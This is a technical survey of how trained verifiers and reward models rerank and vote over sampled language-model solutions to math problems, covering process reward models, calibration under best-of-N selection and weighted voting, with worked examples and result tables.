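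The verifier that made predictions throughout a solution learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, because predicting the outcome from a few opening words is noisy. It eventually performed better because the other verifier soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting throughout the solution encourages the verifier to assess the reasoning instead of memorising the right answer. Memorising is easy here because the verifier trains on 100 solutions to each problem, and all the correct ones end in the same number.

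Results with dropout suggest that scoring every token helps mainly by preventing overfitting. Dropout switches off a random 20% of the signals along certain paths in the network during training, which makes memorising harder. It only slightly improved the verifier that predicts after every token, but it brought the one that makes a single prediction up to about the same level.

The language-modelling loss also improved the verifier. The correctness predictors described earlier leave this loss out because it would teach them to imitate wrong answers. Cobbe and colleagues avoided that problem by applying it only to the reference solutions, which they repeated often enough to make up half the training mix. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built verifiers from GPT-4 without dropout or the language-modelling loss, so neither is essential with a stronger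 starting model. Using cross-entropy instead of squared error gave much the same results.

### What verification achieved

With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter system with verification slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Verification improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Reranking didn't reduce the compute needed to answer a question, though. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring them with another model of the same size therefore takes about 1,200 units of compute (2 × 100 × 6), compared with 175 for one solution from the 175-billion-parameter model. The benefit is that developers can train and store smaller models.

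With few training problems, verification didn't help, probably because the verifier memorised the right answers before it learned anything general about good reasoning. Verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems than smaller ones to beat the baseline.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers may often rely on coarse signs of quality instead of checking each solution thoroughly. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because a larger generator helps regardless of how the verifier works. If 40% of the generator's solutions are correct instead of 20%, even picking one at random gives a correct solution twice as often.

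### Why more samples can make the result worse

The 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of samples rose to 400 per problem, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find.

Suppose that, for a given problem, 1% of the generator's solutions are right and 0.1% are wrong but score higher than any right one. The top-ranked of N sampled solutions is right if the sample includes at least one right solution and none of these high-scoring wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.999ᴺ − 0.989ᴺ.

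| Solutions sampled | At least one is right | At least one fools the verifier | System returns a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 240 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution, so a single wrong solution with a high score can make the final answer wrong. Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the answer is more robust. Among 3,200 samples, the invented problem has about 32 right solutions and three wrong ones that the verifier scores highly, so a vote among the top 30 would favour the right answer by about 27 to 3. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, voting worked best with about the top 30 solutions out of 3,200 samples, and with the top three to five out of 100.

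Drawing new samples for every value of N would make such curves expensive and noisy. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, give a formula that uses one fixed set of N solutions. Sort them from the highest score to the lowest, and let a_j be 1 if the solution in place j is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected accuracy from k of these solutions is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} a_j\,\frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

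The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k solutions in which solution j has the highest score. For example, if five solutions ranked from highest score to lowest are wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong, accuracy is 0.4 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2, 0.4 for k = 3, 0.2 for k = 4 and 0 for k = 5.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If a problem asks how many pens are in two boxes of two pens each, a solution that adds the numbers instead of multiplying them still reaches 4. Checking only the final answer marks this solution correct, although the same method would fail with three boxes. Such solutions are called false positives, and training on them teaches the verifier to accept bad reasoning.

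A verifier's score can sometimes disagree with a solution's label and still be right about the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution that counted as correct because it reached the right number, but its reasoning was faulty and their verifier gave it a low score.

Process reward models deal with false positives by scoring each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained one on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. People marked each step of solutions from a GPT-4-based generator as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

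To get more from the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current process reward model scored highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller experiment with automatic labels, selecting solutions this way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

The process reward model's score for a solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. This favours short solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a ten-step solution scores 0.60. Using the lowest step probability as the score would give both solutions 0.95, but the product worked best.

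The process reward model selected a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A verifier trained on final answers was only slightly better than majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no training. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of samples, so performance does not always decline after 400 samples as it did in the GSM8K experiment.

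#### Separating two benefits of step labels

The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. Their large process reward model stood in for the human labellers, and three verifiers learned from the same solutions:

| Training labels | Best-of-500 result |
|---|---|
| Each step judged by the large model | Best |
| Whole solution judged by the large model | Middle |
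| Whole solution judged by its final answer | Worst |

The gap between the bottom two rows measures the harm done by false positives, because the large model can reject a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. The gap between the top two rows measures the benefit of knowing where a solution went wrong. That knowledge matters most for hard problems, where nearly every solution contains a mistake and the verifier learns little from the label "wrong" alone.

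On 234 questions from exams released after the models' pretraining, the process reward model chose a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The final-answer verifier beat voting overall only because of one set of contest problems, where it scored 49.1% and voting scored 32.8%. Voting scored higher in calculus, chemistry and physics.

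### Labelling steps without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with sampled continuations. To label a step, a model called the completer finishes the solution from that step eight times, and a program checks the final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

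The soft label estimates the chance of success from the current point, which the original verifier learns to predict after every token. Eight continuations give a more precise estimate than the outcome of one solution. But a step's chance of success isn't the same as its correctness. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will be right 34% of the time, and the hard label will be 1. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time after a valid step in a difficult problem, the hard label will be 0 in 43% of cases. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels because they fitted into ordinary language-model training. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) instead trains on the exact percentages.

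Labelling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations if eight are sampled per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using a binary search to find the first mistake. If no continuation from the halfway point reaches the correct answer, the mistake is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution then needs only four checks, or 32 continuations.

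*Math-Shepherd* sampled 256 solutions per problem from three generators with 34 to 70 billion parameters. The table averages the results across the three generators. Weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| Final-answer verifier, best-of-256 | 91.5% | 43.1% |
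| Final-answer verifier, weighted voting | 91.3% | 44.8% |
| Process reward model, best-of-256 | 92.5% | 45.8% |
| Process reward model, weighted voting | 91.5% | 46.9% |

On GSM8K, training on final answers gave most of the gain, and step labels added one point. On the harder MATH problems, the final-answer verifier was no better than voting, while the process reward model was nearly three points better. The differences on MATH are small for a sample of 500 problems, but the process reward model scored higher than the final-answer verifier with all three generators.

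Proofs have no final number to check, so this way of labelling steps from continuations doesn't work for them. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

### Learning from pairs of solutions

Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifier on pairs, each made of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model to prefer one text over another. With V(y|x) as the probability that the verifier gives to solution y of problem x, and G(y|x) as the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, the loss for a pair is

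$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{V(y^+|x)}{G(y^+|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{V(y^-|x)}{G(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the right solution, y⁻ is the wrong one, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the verifier stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the verifier makes the right solution more probable relative to the wrong one. Anything that depends only on the problem cancels in the subtraction, so the verifier can't reduce the loss by learning which problems are hard. At test time, the score is V(y|x), the probability of the solution's text, not the probability that the solution is right.

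The generator and the training data improved together over three rounds. In each round, the generator sampled 16 solutions per problem. The correct solutions were added to the generator's training set, and all the solutions were added to the verifier's. With LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the system beat earlier methods on maths by 6 to 17 percentage points when choosing from 64 solutions.

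Accuracy levelled off after about 16 candidates, and the lead over majority voting began to shrink beyond 64. With a verifier of the original design, trained on the same GSM8K solutions, accuracy stopped improving after four candidates. This comparison may understate how well the original design works, because Hosseini and colleagues trained only small adapters, whereas Cobbe and colleagues updated the whole model.

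### Reasoning before the verdict

A verifier that outputs a score in one pass has no room to work through the problem. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers to write out a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K = 32 separately sampled checks:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{problem, solution, check}_i)$$

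Averaging limits the damage from a mistake in any one check.

In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services that normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a pair. The sampled solution treated $10 as the price of both services together, so it calculated a discounted cost of $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier scored the solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015.

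Another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the training checks using a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues kept only the checks that reached the correct verdict, and trained the verifier on them without the reference solution. They also continued to train the verifier to write correct solutions, an objective similar to the original language-modelling loss.

A verifier based on Gemma2-9B raised the share of GSM8K problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised the share solved on MATH from 28% to 44.6%. It outperformed conventional verifiers, DPO verifiers and Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to judge the solutions. However, the checks add a lot of computation. With 32 solutions per problem and 32 checks per solution, the verifier writes 1,024 checks per problem. A fair comparison would give the simpler methods the same amount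 of computation for extra samples.

### When the verifier steers the search

A verifier can also score unfinished solutions. In step-level beam search, the generator writes several candidates for the next step, the search keeps the few that the verifier scores highest, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this method with repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution was correct.

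Search beat repeated sampling with a single solution, by more than 20 points in some cases, but its lead disappeared with more solutions. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by a final-answer verifier at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The comparison favoured search, because search generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

The verifier's early mistakes explain most of this. If it discards every partial solution that could have succeeded, the search cannot recover them, whereas repeated sampling discards nothing. In 77% to 89% of the failures of search guided by a final-answer verifier, the verifier had dropped a promising partial solution. The loss was greater on harder problems. For DeepSeekMath at 32 solutions, it was 3 points at the easiest level of MATH and 24 at the hardest, and it reached 33 points when the training data left out the hardest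 level. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, made the selection more accurate.

This decline has a different cause from the one on GSM8K. Extra samples in best-of-N never remove correct solutions from the pool, so the decline there comes from the verifier picking a wrong solution at the end. In beam search, the verifier removes candidates before the final choice. Yu and colleagues didn't test the final choice, so their results don't show that reranking complete solutions gets worse with more samples.

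### Where trained verifiers stand now

Current language models can check solutions without any special training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Their system samples solutions until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy equals the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right, so they define

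verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy.

Suppose half of a generator's solutions are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier's precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, a gain of 0.25 over the generator's accuracy of 0.5. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones instead, its precision falls to 0.60 and the gain to 0.10.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of another model family. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted. Part of the difference in gain may come from how the gains were averaged, since the models paired with a strong model from other families are often weaker and have more room to improve. Gains were larger in maths and logic than in factual recall.

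Reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These results come from prompted verifiers. A trained verifier learns from labelled examples of the generator's mistakes, so starting it from the generator, as in the original recipe, may do less harm.

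The original method is still in use, with voting as the final step. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), which concerns models small enough to run on personal devices, trains a small verifier head on 16 sampled solutions to each MATH training problem and uses its scores to weight votes. The case for voting has also grown stronger, since in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), weighted voting over 128 solutions was on average more than 10 points more accurate than picking the highest-scored one.

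Whether a verifier improves on unweighted voting depends on the problems. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two on problems where 32 sampled solutions included both right and wrong ones. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a learned verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. On 472 GSM8K problems, the verifier's accuracy was 76.5% and voting's was about 75.4%, which is not a clear difference for that many problems. When most of the solutions were right, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing, so a verifier is most useful when the right answer is in the minority.

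Votes can also come from several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among independently trained models can beat process reward models, provided the models tend to make different mistakes. This method needs no labels, but it requires running every model.

Training a verifier now looks most worthwhile when the task is to write a proof, where voting on answers is impossible. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports how many invalid proofs different methods caught while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, chosen because it is weak on these problems. In the voting method, the model judges each proof 16 times and the vote is taken among those verdicts.

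| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompted verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, untrained | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify has two parts, a proposer and a validator, and reinforcement learning on labelled errors can improve the validator. This training helped a great deal on Putnam100, slightly on FirstProof-Eval and not at all on Hard2Verify. The trained version also needed about a quarter of the computation to catch as many invalid proofs as the untrained one. Each test set contains only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit on wrongly rejecting valid proofs allows one or two such errors, and a single proof could noticeably change the results.

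## Choosing between a correctness predictor and a reranking verifier

Developers can train a correctness predictor and a verifier on the same right-or-wrong labels with the same loss, so that both output a probability that an answer is right. A model that gave every solution its exact chance of being right would be ideal for both predicting correctness and reranking, because the best solution to pick is the one most likely to be right. Real models' estimates are inexact, and the errors that matter for predicting correctness differ from those that matter for reranking.

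| | Correctness predictor | Reranking verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is this answer to be right? | Which of these solutions is most likely to be right? |
| Training data | Usually one answer to each of many questions | Usually many solutions to each problem |
| Loss | Cross-entropy or squared error on single labels | The same, or a loss on pairs of solutions |
| Information given | Question and answer, sometimes the target model's name | Problem and solution, occasionally the other candidates too |
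| Test measure | ECE, Brier score and AUROC over all questions | Accuracy of the chosen solutions for a given N |
| Typical failure | Learns which questions are hard but not which answers are wrong | Gives a high score to a persuasive wrong solution |

### Why best-of-N needs only an order

Best-of-N compares solutions to one problem with each other and never with solutions to another problem. Let s(x, y) be the log odds that a verifier gives to solution y of problem x, and let b(x) be any amount that depends on the problem alone. Adding b(x) to every score leaves the choice unchanged:

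$$\arg\max_y\,\bigl[s(x,y)+b(x)\bigr]=\arg\max_y\,s(x,y)$$

Suppose a verifier gives two solutions to a problem log odds of 2 and 0, which are probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. Subtracting 3 from both log odds lowers the probabilities to 0.27 and 0.05. Best-of-N still returns the first solution, but a system that shows only answers above 0.65 would withhold it. Calibration depends on b(x) because it is measured by grouping answers to different problems by their scores.

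A predictor whose score depends only on the question's difficulty can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives every solution to a problem the same score, so best-of-N selection picks one at random.

AUROC doesn't separate the ability to predict which questions a model will get right from the ability to pick the right answer to one question, since most of the pairs it compares match a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. Xiao and colleagues mention reranking as a use for predictors with a high AUROC. But their predictor for Llama3.1-8B, which had an AUROC of 0.857, reached 0.735 from the question alone, and information about the question alone can't help choose between two answers to it.

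The same problem affects verifiers. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) compares small classifiers trained on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states by AUROC, which it describes as directly related to best-of-N performance. On competition maths problems, classifiers that read only the first few tokens of a response did clearly better than chance, although there was hardly any solution to judge yet. They were probably relying on how hard the problem was. A better test for a verifier is to compute the AUROC separately for each problem that has both right and wrong solutions, then average the results.

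### A loss on pairs can't find the missing amount

The choice of loss determines whether training can find the correct b(x). For a right solution y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻ to the same problem, a common loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

As in the DPO loss described earlier, any b(x) cancels in the subtraction. The table shows three verifiers that differ only in b(x).

| Log odds (right, wrong) | Probabilities | Loss on the pair | Total cross-entropy on the two labels |
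|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.95, 0.73 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1, −1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| −1, −3 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.36 |

The loss on the pair is the same in every row, so training on it doesn't favour any one of these verifiers. Cross-entropy is lowest in the middle row. Its slope with respect to b(x) is the sum of the predicted probabilities minus the number of right solutions, so cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the two are equal. In the middle row, one solution is right and the probabilities sum to 0.73 + 0.27 = 1.

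Training on pairs also leaves out every problem whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect, and those problems contain the clearest information about difficulty. Post-hoc calibration can't recover this information, because it applies the same function to every problem and b(x) varies between problems.

### How picking the best solution breaks calibration

Even a verifier with well-calibrated scores can become badly overconfident once a system returns only the highest-scored solution.

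Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 90% of samples score 0.9, and 92% of those are right. On hard problems, 2% of samples score 0.9, and none of those are right. All other samples score lower. If we take 500 samples from each group, 450 on easy problems and 10 on hard problems score 0.9. Of these 460 samples, 414 are right, which is 90%, so the score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated.

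Now the system draws 100 independent samples for each problem and returns one with the highest score. Almost every easy problem gets at least one sample scored 0.9, and a hard problem has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting one. Out of 100 problems, about 93 (50 easy and 43 hard) therefore return an answer scored 0.9, but only 46 of those answers are right.

| Samples per problem | Hard problems that yield a 0.9 | Returned answers scored 0.9 that are right |
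|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 18% | 78% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 46% |

The scores of individual samples are as accurate in the last row as in the first, but a larger search finds more of the rare wrong solutions with high scores. These solutions can also make a verifier's choices worse beyond 400 samples. However, calibration can fail even when accuracy doesn't fall. If the generator never solves the hard problems, returning a wrong solution scored at 0.9 instead of one scored at 0.2 leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the system more overconfident.

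Developers could refit the scores on returned answers, which would turn 0.9 into 0.49. That correction would be right only for 100 samples per problem. A system with a threshold of 0.65 would also stop showing these answers, including those to easy problems, which are right 92% of the time.

A method that uses all 100 scores could tell easy problems from hard ones, which the top score alone cannot do. About 90 of the 100 samples score 0.9 on an easy problem, and about two do on a hard one.

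### Accuracy and calibration on the same solutions

In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the accuracy of best-of-N and the ECE of the answers it returned. Their generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 224 training problems and used these solutions to train several verifiers with cross-entropy. One verifier was a probe that reads the generator's hidden state at the last token of the final answer.

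They also tried weighted voting with the probe's scores, dividing each answer's total by the total for all answers so that the results summed to one. A third method, the multi-sequence verifier, processes all the candidates together before scoring any of them.

The results below are for Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. The ECE covers only the returned answers.

| Samples (N) | Probe: accuracy | ECE | Weighted voting: accuracy | ECE | Joint verifier: accuracy | ECE |
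|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 0.121 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 28.9% | 0.230 | 29.1% | 0.440 | 28.9% | 0.170 |
| 16 | 31.8% | 0.330 | 31.6% | 0.320 | 32.0% | 0.178 |
| 64 | 33.4% | 0.419 | 32.1% | 0.289 | 35.4% | 0.130 |

As N rose from 1 to 64, the probe picked right answers more often, but its ECE rose by 0.30, to more than three times its initial value. Only a third of the answers it returned at N = 64 were right, yet their average score was about 0.75 if the probe was overconfident at every score. The rise in ECE is too large to be explained by differences between training runs, which changed it by about 0.08 either way, or by chance, which alone would give an ECE of about 0.05 on a test set of 448 problems.

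Kim and colleagues argue that a verifier's calibration directly determines how well best-of-N works. Their results at N = 4 contradict this. Weighted voting and the joint verifier were almost equally accurate, but their expected calibration errors were 0.440 and 0.170 respectively.

Weighted voting did so badly on ECE because dividing by the total removes any information about the problem's difficulty. Suppose four solutions reach different answers and score 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Judging by these scores, all four are probably wrong, but dividing by their total gives the top answer a probability of 0.50. With only one sample, the answer would always get a probability of 1.

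#### Scoring the candidates together

The joint verifier takes as input the generator's hidden states for the tokens of every final answer. A single transformer layer combines information across these answers, with separate channels for all answers, answers from the same solution and equivalent answers. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that reached each answer. Finally, it averages the log odds of equivalent answers, since they must all be right or all wrong.

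This design lets the joint verifier estimate difficulty from the whole set of candidates, and training with cross-entropy on single labels encourages this. Its scores can also differ from the vote. In one example from Kim and colleagues, only one of 16 solutions was right. Weighted voting gave its answer a low score because no other solution agreed, while the joint verifier did not penalise it for that.

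On AIME, a set of contest problems, the joint verifier's expected calibration error (ECE) for answers chosen from 64 candidates was 0.075, compared with 0.301 for the probe. The gap was smaller on the easier MATH benchmark, at 0.132 compared with 0.185. These are large improvements, but an ECE of 0.13 is still too high for a system that has to decide which answers to withhold. The main results also come from a very small generator whose solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens.

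### Voting needs more than an order

Adding an amount that depends only on the problem to every solution's score doesn't change which solution best-of-N picks, but it can change which answer wins a weighted vote. The vote adds up one weight per solution, so adding b to every weight adds 20b to the total for an answer with 20 votes but only 5b for an answer with five.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the best weight for each vote. Let p be the verifier's score for a solution, q the generator's accuracy on this problem, and m the number of different final answers. The weight is

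$$w=\ln\frac{P(p\mid\text{right})}{P(p\mid\text{wrong})}+\ln\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term is the evidence from the verifier, and the second depends only on the problem. The derivation assumes that samples are independent and that wrong solutions are spread evenly over the wrong answers. But generators often repeat the same mistake, so the formula will sometimes give too much weight to votes for a wrong answer.

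Bayes' rule gives a simpler reading. The verifier's term plus ln(q/(1 − q)) is the log odds that the solution is right, given both its score and the difficulty of the problem. Writing P for that probability,

$$w=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}+\ln(m-1)$$

The best weight therefore comes from a probability calibrated for each problem, which an ideal correctness predictor would output. The weight is negative when P is below 1/m, so a solution less likely to be right than a random guess among the m answers should count against the answer it gives.

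Which answer has more evidence behind it can depend on how hard the problem is for the generator. Suppose one solution reaches answer A and three reach answer B. The verifier's score for the first solution is eight times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones, and its scores for the other three are equally common among right and wrong solutions. If the generator solves the problem with probability q, and r = q/(1 − q), the evidence for A is 8r and the evidence for B is r³. When q is 0.8, r is 4 and B wins by 64 to 32. When q is 0.5, r is 1 and A wins by 8 to 1.

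#### What recalibrated weights gained

Kuang and colleagues tested several ways of weighting votes, using five generators of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and seven process reward models. In most cases, the best weight was the log odds of the verifier's score minus a constant. They chose the constant that gave the most accurate votes on 1,000 labelled problems. The table shows average accuracy across the five generators on MATH, with 32 solutions per problem. The last column uses weights calculated from the correct answers, which a real system would not have.

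| Process reward model | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Raw scores as weights | Log-odds weights | Weights set with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |

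Log-odds weights beat raw scores with all four models, though the gain for Qwen-PRM800K-7B was only 0.2 points. Across 35 pairs of generator and reward model, log-odds weights were more accurate than raw scores while using about 37% of the computation on MATH and about 21% on a smaller set of 500 problems.

Part of the gain comes from negative weights. Raw scores are never below zero, so ten solutions scored at 0.1 can outvote one scored at 0.9. The researchers also tried a simpler weight, the raw score minus a constant, and it too beat raw scores with all four models in the table. The best constant was above zero for every generator, so low-scored solutions should count against their answers.

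Because the researchers chose the constant for voting accuracy, these results don't show that the adjusted scores are calibrated probabilities. Kuang and colleagues tested calibration more directly in another experiment, which estimated q for new problems. They fitted a correction to each reward model's scores on labelled problems, then averaged the corrected scores of each new problem's solutions. For most reward models, the estimate was still wrong by more than 0.2 on average. The corrected scores were better than assuming the same accuracy for every problem, but they evidently give only a rough idea of how hard a problem is.

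Errors of that size distort a vote considerably. If the generator's true accuracy on a problem is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.7, the error adds 0.85 to every vote, so an answer with 20 votes gains 17 and one with five gains about 4. This may be why the version that estimated q generally did worse than the two that used a simple constant.

In a further test with Llama3.1-Mistral-8B, supplying the true q raised that version's accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%. Some of this gain comes from information that a real system wouldn't have. For example, if 60% of the solutions agree on an answer and q is 0.1, that answer must be wrong. The researchers also tried to train a model to predict the right weights for each problem, but it fitted the data poorly and didn't generalise well.

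### Whether the model should know who wrote the answer

Xiao and colleagues distinguish the two methods differently. They argue that reward models score an answer without information about which model produced it, whereas a correctness predictor should have that information so that it can use the model's record on similar questions.

Giving the predictor the target model's name could matter for calibration. Suppose the predictor can't check the answers to a group of questions, and one target model gets 80% of them right while another gets 50%. With the names, it can output 0.80 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. Without them, and with equal numbers of answers from each model, it does best by outputting 0.65 for every answer. Its ECE on the mixed test set is then zero, but its probabilities are 15 points too low for the first model and 15 points too high for the second.

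In best-of-N with a single generator, the generator's name is the same for every candidate. If the name shifts every score by the same amount, it can't affect which candidate is chosen.

The experiment with model names supports the argument only weakly. Removing the names lowered the eight-model predictor's accuracy but barely changed its AUROC, which is roughly what a shift in the scores would produce. However, a shift should also have raised the ECE, which stayed at 0.034. The predictor that read full responses was also well calibrated on two models absent from its training data, although it could not have learned from their names how often they were correct. Including the name takes no extra work, but labelled answers from the target model are much more useful for checking and correcting the probabilities.

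The claim that a verifier can ignore which model wrote an answer is less well supported. In the voting experiments, the best constant for the same reward model's scores differed between generators, so a score of 0.4 might count in favour of one generator's answer and against another's.

A verifier that is poorly matched to the generator may also rank its solutions in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a popular process reward model, to choose among 64 solutions from their 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

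| Benchmark | One random solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Joint verifier trained on this generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6% | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| AIME | 27.5% | 44.0% | 51.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1% | 39.1% | 53.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 23.4% | 35.4% |

On the last two benchmarks, the reward model did slightly worse than picking a solution at random. This generator writes long solutions with many changes of direction, and the reward model was probably trained on few like them. The comparison can't separate the effects of an unfamiliar generator and an unfamiliar style, but either is a good reason to test a verifier on the generator it will be used with. Piotrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that verifiers built from language models don't transfer well between generators.

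### One score for both jobs

Systems use the scores from some recent verifiers both to choose among solutions and to decide whether to stop or try again. Deciding whether to stop requires scores that are comparable across problems.

Piotrowski and colleagues built LiLaVe, a verifier that reads the generator's hidden states at the last 16 tokens of a solution, in five layers. A set of decision trees turns each of these 80 states into a probability that the answer is right, and LiLaVe averages the probabilities. The researchers trained it on answers to 1,000 questions per benchmark. It needs far less computation than a verifier that is itself a language model.

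The score can rank solutions for best-of-N or weight their votes. LiLaVe also has two uses that depend on a threshold. In conditional voting, the generator writes one solution, and the system accepts it if its score is above the threshold. Otherwise, the generator writes n more and the system takes a vote. If the system accepts 70% of first solutions and n is 16, it generates an average of 1 + 0.3 × 16 = 5.8 solutions per problem. In conditional self-correction, the generator revises its answer only when the score is below the threshold, because models asked to revise everything often turn right answers into wrong ones.

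Developers have to tune these thresholds separately, so LiLaVe's good AUROC isn't enough. However, conditional voting has the advantage of applying the threshold to a single sample before selecting anything, so calibration measured on ordinary samples still holds. A threshold applied to the best of 100 solutions would have the problem described above.

#### Scores for unfinished solutions

A system can save more computation by stopping before the solutions are complete. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* gives the generator adapters that switch on only for a special verification token. The generator can then score its own partial solution in one pass and continue writing as before.

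The training target at token t of a solution with T tokens is

$$c_t=0.5+(y-0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target starts at 0.5 and moves in a straight line towards the label. With squared error, the best output for a solution of known length with a 90% chance of success is 0.5 + 0.4t/T. After 600 of 6,000 tokens, this is 0.54, and only at the end does it reach 0.90. A score partway through is therefore not a probability of success, even if training works perfectly.

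The score can still help decide which solutions to continue. A promising solution that will take only 3,000 tokens gets 0.58 at the same point, so the method prefers shorter solutions. When the system dropped low-scoring solutions partway through, its final solutions were often about 20% shorter than those from ordinary best-of-N.

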